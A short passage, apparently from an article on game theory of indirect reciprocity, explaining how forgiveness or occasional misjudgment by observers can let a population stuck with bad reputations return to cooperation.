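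Forgiveness can also help in their theory. Under 12 of the 128 combinations, a population in which most players have a bad reputation can stay that way, because bad players seldom meet enough good ones to regain a good reputation. An observer who sometimes mistakes a bad player for a good one can restart cooperation.
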